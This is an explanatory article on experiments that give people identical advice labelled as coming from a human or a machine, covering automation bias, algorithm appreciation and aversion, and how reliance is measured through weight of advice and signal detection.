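# Experiments that give people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or from a machine

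## What does a source-label experiment test?

In a source-label experiment, researchers study how people take advice by giving every participant the same advice and varying only the source label, which states who or what produced it. Some participants read that the advice comes from a computer, an algorithm or an AI (a machine label), and others read that it comes from a person or a group of people (a human label). Psychologists have used the design since the 1990s to test whether people who follow a machine's wrong advice do so because a machine gave it.

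A study that doesn't compare the two labels cannot show whether the label matters, however large the effect it finds. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

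The study lacks two comparisons. The first is with radiologists reading alone, a gap that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 79.7% already includes any help from the correct suggestions, so the drop of 60 points probably overstates the harm from the wrong ones. The second is with a human adviser. The inexperienced readers averaged five months of mammography experience, and they rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. They might have followed the same wrong categories just as often if a senior colleague had suggested them, but the study didn't test this because nobody saw a suggestion with a human label.

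### Automation bias and three explanations for it

Dratsch and colleagues describe their result as automation bias, which they define as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems. "Favour" implies a comparison with some other source, which is absent from the older definition. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation, coined the term in 1996. They wrote that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, *A Framework of Automation Use*, 2001). In this sense, automation bias means taking the machine's cue and skipping the search for information, or the checking, that the task calls for.

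The shortcut can lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the adviser did not report it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

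Skitka concluded that at least the omission errors arise only where people have an automated aid. The experiment does not establish this, because it compared students who had an aid only with students who had none. A human lookout who called out nearly every event might have made the students just as inattentive. The experiment had no comparison for commission errors, because students without an aid received no wrong instructions to obey.

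Mosier and Skitka offered three explanations for this, and Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework on them. The simplest is that people save effort by accepting the answer already on the screen, which is usually right. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). This explanation doesn't require the answer to come from a machine.

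In deference to authority, by contrast, people follow the machine because they believe it is more reliable than other sources, including themselves. One form of this belief is the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or consistent than people. Dzindolet and colleagues add that trust in the aid matters only relative to trust in oneself. A person who rates a machine highly may still ignore it if she rates herself higher. Radiologists who give the AI a nine and themselves a two are in the opposite position.

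Mosier and Skitka's remaining explanation is diffusion of responsibility. People often try less hard in a group than they would alone because they feel less responsible for the result. A person paired with a machine may likewise feel that watching the gauges is now the machine's job.

Skitka's data give some support to each. In the flight simulator, students who said the aid allowed them to off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, and so did students who believed the aid made them more accurate. These are correlations with questionnaire answers the students gave afterwards, and someone who has just relied on an aid for an hour has reason to say it helped.

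A second set of studies in the same NASA report gives more direct evidence for effort-saving. Seventy students imagined that they were pilots. The computer reported a fire in one engine, the gauges showed that the other was failing, and the students had to decide which to shut down. This time the description gave them the contrary evidence and the reliability of both sources, so they did not have to look for either. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Skitka inferred that the students in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighed them and dismissed them. The inference is reasonable, though a choice on paper is very different from a busy simulated flight, and the studies compared the computer with gauges, not with a person.

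In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) still find two competing accounts of the bias in the literature. One attributes it to mental shortcuts, the other to excessive trust in the machine's authority. They propose to call the bias weak when a person follows the machine without consulting easily accessible contrary evidence, and strong when the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They also report that Skitka and her colleagues, in a 2000 paper, found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers decide better than people.

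### What each comparison isolates

A label experiment helps distinguish between explanations for why people follow advice. If they follow it to save effort, the label should make no difference, because the same answer saves the same effort whoever supplied it. The label should matter if people are deferring to the adviser's authority, and it may matter if they want to share responsibility.

Another, simpler process is anchoring, in which people are drawn toward a value or an answer just because they have seen it, whoever gave it. Unlike effort-saving, anchoring can affect people who check the evidence, because they check it with a particular answer already in mind. Any experiment that shows people a wrong answer will produce some anchoring, and a researcher who sees only the final error rate can easily mistake anchoring for trust in machines.

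To see how to separate these things, suppose researchers randomly assign participants to four groups and ask them all the same question. Three of the groups also see the same wrong answer.

| Group (invented figures) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No advice | 30% |
| Wrong advice, no source named | 45% |
| Wrong advice, human label | 50% |
| Wrong advice, machine label | 52% |

Seeing a wrong answer with no source named raises the error rate by 15 points, from 30% to 45%. Anchoring and effort-saving are both part of this effect, and the error rates alone can't separate them. To do that, researchers would have to record whether people opened the evidence. Naming a person as the source adds 5 points (to 50%), and naming a machine adds 7 (to 52%). Only the 2-point difference between the human and machine labels bears on whether people defer to machines more than to other people.

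Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people rely more on advice labelled as a machine's than on the same advice labelled as a person's, and algorithm aversion when they rely less. Some authors, including Jovchevski and colleagues, use "aversion" only for people who reject an algorithm after seeing it fail. Neither term implies that the reliance is wise or unwise. In the invented experiment, appreciation does harm because the advice is wrong. If the advice had been correct, the same tendency would have lowered the error rate.

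Much of the medical literature compares only the top and bottom rows of such a table. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. This is better evidence than the mammography study provides, because the unaided baseline shows that the false marks did damage. But the 40-point drop corresponds to the whole 22-point difference between 30% and 52% in the invented example. Of those 22 points, 15 had nothing to do with naming a source, and only 2 came from naming a machine rather than a person.

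*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Under that rule, up to 52% of participants in the invented experiment could show automation bias, even though 30% get the question wrong without advice. In a 1992 flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional one. The pilots were using different equipment, so the 50-point gap is not a label effect either.

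Few published experiments include the second row, the wrong advice with no source named, probably for practical reasons. A hospital that wants to know what happens when it installs a system will naturally compare using it with working unaided. A psychologist interested in trust can compare the two labels directly, without the extra money and participants that a third group would require. Unlabelled advice also makes participants wonder where it came from. If it appears on a computer screen, many may assume that software produced it, which would have the same effect as a machine label. The 5 and the 7 points are therefore less secure than the 2, which does not depend on what people assume about an unnamed source. Even the 2 points need careful interpretation, because the word "AI" or "expert" can change more than who or what participants think the adviser is.

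Detecting small differences also takes many participants. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance level, 80% chance of finding the difference), researchers need about 160 people per group to detect the 15-point difference between no advice and unlabelled advice, if each person answers once. To tell 50% from 52%, they need about 9,800 per group. Asking each person many questions reduces the number of people needed, but if an experiment with a few dozen participants finds "no difference" between the labels, it mostly shows that the difference is not huge.

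### Expecting more of machines, or using whatever answer is there

Dzindolet and colleagues drew an early distinction between two ideas with similar names. They use "bias toward automation" for people's expectation, before any experience with an aid, that an automated one will make fewer mistakes than a human one. They reserve "automation bias" for the shortcut that Mosier and Skitka described. In a footnote they add that the cues "would not have to come from an automated aid", and that they would expect people to use a human adviser's decisions as a shortcut too. On their view, then, the shortcut is not specific to machines, although its name implies that it is.

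Their evidence for the shortcut comes from comparing studies that showed people the advice before they answered with studies that showed it afterwards. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a soldier was hiding in it. In one experiment, an automated detector's verdict appeared before they answered. They erred in 27% of cases when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, which the researchers read as more misuse (relying on an aid too much) than disuse (relying on it too little). In related studies from 1999, the verdict appeared only after the students had answered. At the end, they chose whether a reward should depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own.

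The second group did not choose the detector, which counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines. It fits the idea that an answer influences people when they see it before forming their own. This evidence is indirect, as the researchers say, because answering a question is different from choosing whose score to be paid on. The 27% also includes mistakes that the students would probably have made without any advice, since some of the soldiers were hard to spot.

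A label experiment can test the prediction about human advice. Suppose the bottom two groups in the invented example had both erred 50% of the time. If the errors came from an authority specific to machines, the machine-label group should have erred more often, so equal rates count against that explanation. They do not count against effort-saving or anchoring, which both predict equal rates, and they do not show that authority plays no part. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez concludes that over-reliance is not specific to machines, which seems right. But an expert is also an authority, and physicians may have deferred to both.

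An average can also look neutral when people lean in opposite directions. In Skitka's engine study, some students regularly preferred the gauges and others the computer. Their individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, but the mean was 0.01, about what it would be if every student were indifferent. The same could happen with human and machine labels, so equal averages rule out a general deference to machines but not deference among some people.

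If the labels had made a difference, that would not have refuted the effort-saving explanation either. People may take shortcuts more readily when they believe the source is reliable, and the machine heuristic would then determine when they stop checking. Authority and effort-saving would be parts of one process, and comparing the labels would measure only how much the belief about machines contributes to it.

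## What changes when advice is relabelled from human to machine?

Suppose an experimenter gives everyone the same estimate, but tells half the participants that it comes from "an algorithm trained on thousands of cases" and the other half that it comes from "another participant". If people rely more on the algorithm, they may be responding to its training rather than showing algorithm appreciation, since the other participant may never have seen a single case. They will probably also assume that the algorithm is more accurate, that it has nothing to gain by misleading them, and that nobody in particular will answer for its mistakes.

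Any of these beliefs could change how much people rely on advice, and most could do so even if every adviser were human. Patients, for example, would presumably rather hear from a doctor who has seen thousands of cases than from a stranger in the waiting room. To isolate the effect of the word "algorithm", an experimenter has to make the two labels equal on every other point or vary those points separately.

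### Accuracy and objectivity

Assumed accuracy is the simplest belief to control, because the experimenter can tell both groups that the adviser is right in, say, 70% of cases. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, point to a 2018 study in which the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray instead gave the two advisers different success rates, 95% for a computer system called HealthComp and 75% for a "Dr. Jones". Participants favoured the computer, although participants in most of Bigman and Gray's other studies of moral decisions had favoured the human. The computer's higher success rate could explain this preference without any special regard for machines.

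Objectivity is harder to control because many people consider it part of what "machine" means. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) showed 84 participants advice labelled as coming from either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Participants thought the expert system was more objective and rational, even though the arguments were the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice carried the machine label and appeared as "production rules", the if–then statements in which such programs store knowledge. The format of advice can therefore add to the effect of a label, so an experimenter who shows a machine's advice as rules and a person's as prose changes both the label and the format.

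*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that participants in the 1998 experiment also agreed more with the same argument when it was labelled as coming from the expert system. This fits the machine heuristic but does not prove that people agreed because they thought the source was objective. They may instead have been responding to the word "expert", which appeared in the label "expert system" but not in the label "human".

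An experimenter can try to equalise perceived objectivity by telling participants that both advisers applied the same written criteria to the same data. Otherwise, it is better to measure perceived objectivity separately from perceived ability, as Kares, König and colleagues (2023) did in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*. Their 170 participants, most of them psychology students, imagined that they managed hiring for a company. They received a shortlist of 12 out of 103 applicants, supposedly drawn up by a "human resources employee", an "automated system" or both working together. When the shortlist had equal numbers of men and women, participants rated the system about half a point less able than the employee on a five-point scale. They also rated it almost half a point more unbiased, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).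 If both differences are real, the machine label lowered perceived ability but raised perceived objectivity, and a single question about trust would have combined the two effects.

### Expertise

Hou and Jung suspected that whether a study found algorithm aversion or appreciation depended on which human the machine was compared with. Studies that found aversion had usually compared it with a physician, an expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation had usually compared it with other participants. To test this, they tried to produce both results with the same task.

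Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered questions such as how many inches long a red line was, given the combined length of that line and a blue one. They then saw an adviser's number and could revise their own. Researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 40, sees 48 and ends at 44 has a weight of 0.5. The advice was always the participant's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9, regardless of its labelled source.

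In the first experiment, the human was another Mechanical Turk worker and the machine was an "Artificial Intelligence System" with a grand name such as Galaxy II. Participants were told that both had scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.57 for the AI and 0.45 for the worker. In the second experiment, the human advice was labelled as coming from a group of experts with years of experience, and the machine advice as coming from an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. The new wording turned appreciation of the machine into aversion, with an average weight of 0.58 for the experts and 0.45 for the algorithm.

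Participants also rated each adviser's competence, and these ratings reversed in the same way. Once Hou and Jung controlled for the ratings, the label no longer predicted how far people moved toward the advice. This supports their view that perceived expertise drove the difference, but the support is limited because participants rated the advisers after deciding whether to follow the advice and may have adjusted their ratings to fit that decision.

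A third experiment put six labels side by side, each with its own description:

| Label in Hou and Jung's third experiment | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm combining several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
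| Worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 |

Most of the variation came from the choice of human label, since the three human labels span 0.28 while the three machine labels lie within 0.10 of each other. A researcher who had compared only the AI and worker labels would have reported appreciation, and one who had compared only the algorithm and expert labels would have reported aversion. But after Hou and Jung corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two human labels, so no machine label differed significantly from any human one.

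Hou and Jung argue that giving both advisers the same description does not make the labels equal, because the nouns carry expectations of their own. They note that under identical descriptions the AI beat the worker by 0.20, whereas the computer's lead over the person, 0.12, was inconclusive. But with about 43 people per label, the experiment could not distinguish between gaps of those sizes. Their general point doesn't depend on this comparison. "Ten years of experience" sounds natural for a doctor but odd for a program, and words like "training" mean different things for each. Researchers can also vary the human adviser's expertise deliberately, as experiments with expert and novice labels do.

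### The number of people or amount of data

A machine label often suggests more data than a human label, which often names only one person. According to Hou and Jung, the human in one experiment by Logg and colleagues was described as a participant picked at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of all 314. Participants who thought statistically had good reason to prefer the algorithm, because an average of many guesses usually beats a single guess. But participants in another of the experiments still relied more on the algorithm when the human label named an aggregate of 275 people, so the number of people behind the advice cannot explain everything that Logg and colleagues found.

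To separate the effect of the source from the effect of how much data it uses, an experiment has to vary both. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) examined snap judgments of systems that supposedly used either a machine-learning algorithm or the "wisdom of the crowd", each with a small, medium or large amount of data. If people prefer the algorithm at every scale, the amount of data cannot be the reason. If they prefer it only when the labels don't state the amount, they were probably assuming that the machine had more data. A crowd is a better comparison here than an expert, since both a crowd and a training set can plausibly contain thousands of cases. But using a crowd introduces a different contrast, between combining many opinions and reasoning about one case.

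### Suspected motives

People may also follow a machine because they see no reason for it to deceive them. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book an airline ticket with the help of a chat agent presented as either a human or a machine. When the agent asked for a credit card number, participants were more willing to give it to the machine. The difference came from participants who already believed that machines are superior, a belief the researchers measured with five statements. These participants were more willing than others to disclose information to a machine, but no more willing to disclose it to a human.

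This is a useful test of the machine heuristic, because a rule of thumb should affect only people who hold it. But the researchers measured the belief rather than assigning it, so people who hold it may also differ from others in other ways. The participants reported only what they intended to do, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. They were also deciding whether to reveal private information, not whether to accept an answer. Sundar suggested that people may trust machines with their data because machines do not gossip or intend to use it illegally. Someone could believe that without expecting a machine to read a mammogram correctly.

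Experimenters can control what motives people suspect in an adviser by making the adviser's incentives public. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) did this in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, with 262 people recruited through Waseda University in Japan for sessions held between 2022 and 2025. One player, the guesser, tried to name the colour of a hidden pot. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held three red and two blue. In each round the adviser drew three balls, returning each to the pot, and recommended a colour. An unbiased adviser earned points when the guesser was right. A biased adviser earned points whenever the guesser chose one particular colour, whatever the pot's actual colour. Guessers knew only the probability that their adviser was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100%.

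When the human adviser might be biased, guessers followed about 75% of recommendations. They became less willing to follow an adviser the longer the adviser repeated the same colour, and also when the adviser switched colours. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but switching still did. The remaining distrust probably came from doubt about how much the adviser knew.

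In other sessions, a computer program gave the advice. The researchers report that compliance "substantially recovers" with an algorithmic adviser. In their main regression, they estimate a gain of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, so the gain could be between slightly below zero and about 13 points. The program's clearest advantage was that guessers objected less when it repeated itself. As long as bias was possible, they penalised it for switching almost as much as they penalised humans (coefficients of −0.75 and −0.85). The penalty was statistically indistinguishable from zero only when guessers knew that the program was unbiased, and even then the estimate was too imprecise to show that it was smaller than the penalty for an unbiased human.

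The experiment also didn't keep the advice constant. The human advisers were live participants, who gave too much weight to the latest draw. The unbiased ones switched colour an average of 3.7 times in the first ten rounds, compared with 2.6 for the unbiased program. Guessers had also read the program's decision rule, including its 10% chance of error, but had to imagine how a human adviser was thinking. A stricter test would replay one recorded series of recommendations under both labels, with the same information about how the adviser arrived at them.

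### Responsibility, and labels that name both a human and a machine

A person whose advice turns out badly can apologise, explain or lose a job, while a program cannot, though the company that runs it may be liable. An experimenter can equalise accountability by naming the same firm as answerable for the advice under both labels, or by telling participants that they alone bear the loss. Testing whether people follow advice in order to share the blame requires separate experiments.

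Mixed labels, which attribute the advice to a human working with a machine, help show which of these beliefs matter. If people value the machine's computing power, they should rely more on a banker who uses AI than on a banker alone. If they want a person behind the advice, they should rely on both bankers equally and on AI alone less.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) report an experiment run in late 2021 at two branches of a large German savings bank. Customers judged ten personal loans, received advice on whether to invest, and decided again. They read that the advice came from an AI, a banker, or a banker who had worked with an AI. Among the 130 customers analysed, final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a banker and an AI than when it was labelled as coming from an AI alone, after adjusting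 for differences between the loans and the advice.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because bankers had changed the AI's risk rating or recommendation on six of the ten loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, 79% of decisions matched it under the mixed label and 68% under the AI label, so the bankers' changes do not explain the whole gap.

The banker-only group received the same advice as the mixed-label group, but its description mentioned the banker's experience and financial interest instead of the AI and its accuracy. Customers in both groups followed the advice about equally often. Yang and colleagues conclude that people did not value the combination of the banker's and the AI's skills. A large benefit from mentioning the AI looks unlikely, but the result leaves open whether customers thought a banker more competent than an AI.

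For that reason the researchers ran a better controlled experiment online in 2024, with 87 participants in the analysis. Everyone received identical advice, under either the AI label or the mixed label. Both groups read descriptions of similar length and were told that the advice was correct in about 70% of cases. Decisions matched the advice 71% of the time under the mixed label and 65% under the AI label. The raw difference is weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.08, in a test that treats each person's ten decisions as independent), though the researchers report the same pattern after adding controls. They attribute it mainly to emotional trust in a human adviser.

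Kares and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of trust, using shortlists that did not differ systematically between labels. Participants trusted the human and the human–machine team about equally and the automated system less. But they rejected the system's shortlist about as often (39%) as the human's (36%) or the team's (37%). Together the two projects suggest that adding a person to a machine label increases trust in the adviser, though only the bank experiments suggest that it also changes what people do.

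### What a stated accuracy leaves open

If the two groups stop responding differently to the advice once they know the adviser's accuracy, they were probably relying on assumptions about accuracy. If the difference remains, as it seems to have done in Yang and colleagues' online experiment, people may care about something other than accuracy, or may not believe the figure. They may also believe it but expect a human and a machine to make different mistakes.

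It can be reasonable to expect a human and a machine to make different mistakes, even if they are equally accurate. Two advisers who are each right 70% of the time are not equally useful if one misses small losses and the other misses ruinous ones. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's advice to invest had no significant effect on how experts evaluated an investment. The experts thought that such advice required tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and that an AI could not use it effectively. They did not resist the AI's advice against investing in the same way, and the researchers found no such asymmetry for human advice. Telling the experts the AI's overall accuracy would not have removed this belief, because the experimenter would have to state its accuracy separately for advice to invest and advice against investing.

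Stating the accuracy also makes the experiment less like ordinary life, where people seldom know it. A hospital that wants to predict how staff will treat a new system may care about the assumptions staff make about its accuracy, which a stated figure removes. The experimenter can give the figure to a random half of each label group. Comparing the gap between labels with and without the figure then estimates how much of the gap depended on assumed accuracy.

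### Whether participants believe the label

A label can only affect people who notice and believe it. If three in ten participants disregard it, a true difference of 10 percentage points will appear as 7. Most experimenters check attention, which is easier to test than belief. In the online loan experiment, ten of the 100 people recruited could not say afterwards who had advised them, and seven of those ten were in the AI group. The other 90 remembered the label, but some may still have doubted it. Asking everyone at the end who they think really produced the advice would help. Dropping the doubters is risky, because more people will doubt the less believable label, and removing them will leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

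Hou and Jung generated all the advice with a formula instead of using real advisers, and participants learned this only after the experiment. Attentive participants might have become suspicious because the advice was always within nine points of their own answers. The researchers also kept only 47 of 120 participants in the first experiment and 36 of 120 in the second. They had registered the exclusion rules in advance, and the rules were reasonable because many people were dragging the sliders at random. But one rule excluded anyone who had moved sharply away from an adviser's number, and some of those people may have been reacting to the label.

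Using real advisers avoids deceiving participants, but a real person and a real machine seldom give identical advice, as the bank and Waseda experiments show. Yang and colleagues needed a group that received the bankers' advice under an AI label, but left it out because hiding the bankers' part seemed ethically risky. One compromise is to collect answers from a real person and a real machine and use only the cases on which they agree, so that both labels are true and the advice is the same. The four loans with matching advice come close to this. To study wrong advice, the researcher needs cases on which both made the same mistake, and these may be unusually difficult or misleading.

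### Repairing a flawed contrast

An experiment that compares "an algorithm trained on thousands of cases" with "another participant" needs a more comparable human label. The experimenter could describe the advisers as "a specialist who has assessed 5,000 past cases" and "an algorithm that has assessed 5,000 past cases", and say that each was right on 70% of the same test cases. Both descriptions would add that the adviser gains nothing from the participant's choice and that the same clinic is responsible for the advice.

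One difference remains. For a specialist, 5,000 cases may be many years of work, while for an algorithm they may sound like a small data set. The experimenter can find out whether this matters by adding a version of each label with only 50 cases. The results might look like this:

| Label (invented figures) | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Another participant | 0.35 |
| Specialist, 50 past cases | 0.45 |
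| Specialist, 5,000 past cases | 0.55 |
| Algorithm, 50 past cases | 0.40 |
| Algorithm, 5,000 past cases | 0.60 |

The original contrast would have produced a gap of 0.25 between the algorithm with 5,000 cases and the other participant. Of this, 0.20 is the gap between the participant and a specialist with 5,000 cases, and the remaining 0.05 is the gap between that specialist and the algorithm. When both have 50 cases, people rely slightly less on the algorithm than on the specialist. In this example, the algorithm has no fixed advantage or disadvantage, because people expect extra data to improve an algorithm more than extra experience improves a person.

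## How is reliance on advice measured?

Psychologists usually study numerical advice with the judge–advisor task. The participant, or "judge", gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Because the first estimate shows what each person thought before the advice arrived, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, the measure that Hou and Jung used:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

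Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, sees advice of 170 and settles on 152. She has moved 12 of the 30 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 140, and 1 if she had switched to 170.

Typical values are close to this example. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

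Whether a weight of 0.40 is too high or too low depends on the adviser. Logg and colleagues point out that a person advised by one randomly chosen individual should generally average the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.50. A much more accurate adviser should get more weight. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate both parties are before they can call a given weight misuse or disuse.

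### Where the formula misleads

If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the two nearly match, small changes produce very large weights. Someone who first estimates 140, is advised 142 and rounds up to 150 has a weight of 5, which adds 0.5 to the average in a group of ten. The weight is above 1 when people overshoot the advice and below 0 when they move away from it.

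Most researchers replace weights above 1 with 1 and weights below 0 with 0. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, did this and noted that such weights make up less than 5% of cases. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights from -5 to 5. Their participants answered on a slider running from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, and a person who already leaned the adviser's way could reasonably end up more confident than the adviser.

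With truncation, a participant who dislikes algorithms enough to move away from their advice scores 0, the same as one who ignores it. If people move away more often under the machine label, truncation understates their aversion to algorithms.

Advice can affect people even when its weight is 0. In their first experiment, Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals. The advice supposedly came from a well-ranked earlier participant, but a program generated it by adding or subtracting between 5% and 75% of the student's own estimate. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. Yet close advice also raised their confidence most. They apparently took it as confirmation, an effect that the weight of advice doesn't measure.

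### Whether people move, and how far

Different responses to advice can produce the same average weight. An average of 0.40 could come from ten people who each moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or from six who ignored it and four who adopted it completely.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, treat advice-taking as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move toward the advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

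A source label could affect the first step, whether people change their answer, or the second, how much they change it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants identical advice beside a small icon of a person or a computer, and counted an answer as changed if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its length. When the task was to name the period of a painting, people changed 52.3% of their answers under the AI label and 46.0% under the human label. When they had to spot sarcasm, they changed 34.0% under the AI label and 39.8% under the human label. Among the changed answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels in the weight of advice on any of their four tasks. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data and likewise placed the label's effect in the first step.

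The evidence about the second step, how far people move if they move at all, is weaker than it looks, because random assignment makes the full label groups comparable but not the people within them who moved. For example, the AI label might persuade some hesitant people to move a little. Their small adjustments would lower the average distance among movers and could cancel out a real increase among the other movers.

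### Yes-or-no answers

When the answer is yes or no, researchers count how often people switch answers after getting advice and how often they are wrong, because people can't move part of the way toward the advice.

Suppose a participant judges 100 images with an aid that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Her first answer differs from the aid's on 30 images, and she changes 12 of those answers, so her switching rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. She ends up agreeing with 10 of the 20 wrong answers, so her rate of agreement with wrong advice is 50%. On the 80 images where the aid is right, she makes 8 mistakes, an error rate of 10%.

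With only two possible answers, agreeing with wrong advice and being wrong when the aid is wrong are the same thing. With more options they can differ, because a radiologist can reject a wrong category and pick another wrong one. Neither figure shows the effect of the advice. If the participant was wrong on 6 of the 10 images before she saw the aid's answer, the advice misled her on only 4. By the same arithmetic, it corrected her on 8 images.

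*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) shows participants advice only when it contradicts their first answer. The researchers justified this with a small test of ten students, who did not change their answers when the advice agreed with them. The method avoids wasted trials, but participants know that any advice they see will disagree with them. They never see an adviser confirm their answer, which might have built up their trust.

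Reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately also shows whether people have become more discerning or just more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw an AI's assessment of each type of input as well as its overall advice. This raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode incorrect advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The first result alone would have suggested that their judgment had improved. A source label could likewise make people more likely to follow both correct and incorrect advice.

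### Signal detection

Error rates depend both on how well a person can tell the cases apart and on how readily she says yes. A doctor who reports a tumour on every scan will never miss one, even if she can't tell which scans show tumours. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell cases apart separately from the tendency to say yes.

The theory starts from the rates of hits and false alarms. A hit is a "present" answer when there is a tumour, and a false alarm is a "present" answer when there isn't. The theory assumes that each scan gives the doctor an impression, and that the strengths of these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for scans with tumours and one for scans without. Scans with tumours give stronger impressions on average. The doctor answers "present" whenever the impression is stronger than a cut-off, called her criterion.

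Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that she says "present" readily, and a positive c means that she is reluctant. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

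Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, provide figures for a worked case. Students saw images made of random blue and orange dots and said which colour was more common. The researchers treated orange as the signal. Without help, the average hit rate was 0.82 and the average false-alarm rate 0.14. Since z(0.82) is 0.92 and z(0.14) is −1.08, d′ is 0.92 + 1.08 = 2.00, and c is −½ × (0.92 − 1.08) = 0.08, which is almost neutral. With an automated aid, the rates were 0.90 and 0.10, which give a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. (Bartlett and McCarley calculated d′ for each person before averaging, and put the gain at 0.48.)

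### How an aid shifts the criterion

The contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, describes how a person might use an aid's yes-or-no answer. After the aid answers "present", the person lowers her criterion and accepts weaker evidence, and after "absent" she raises it and requires stronger evidence. She still looks at the image herself, and can disagree with the aid if what she sees is clear enough.

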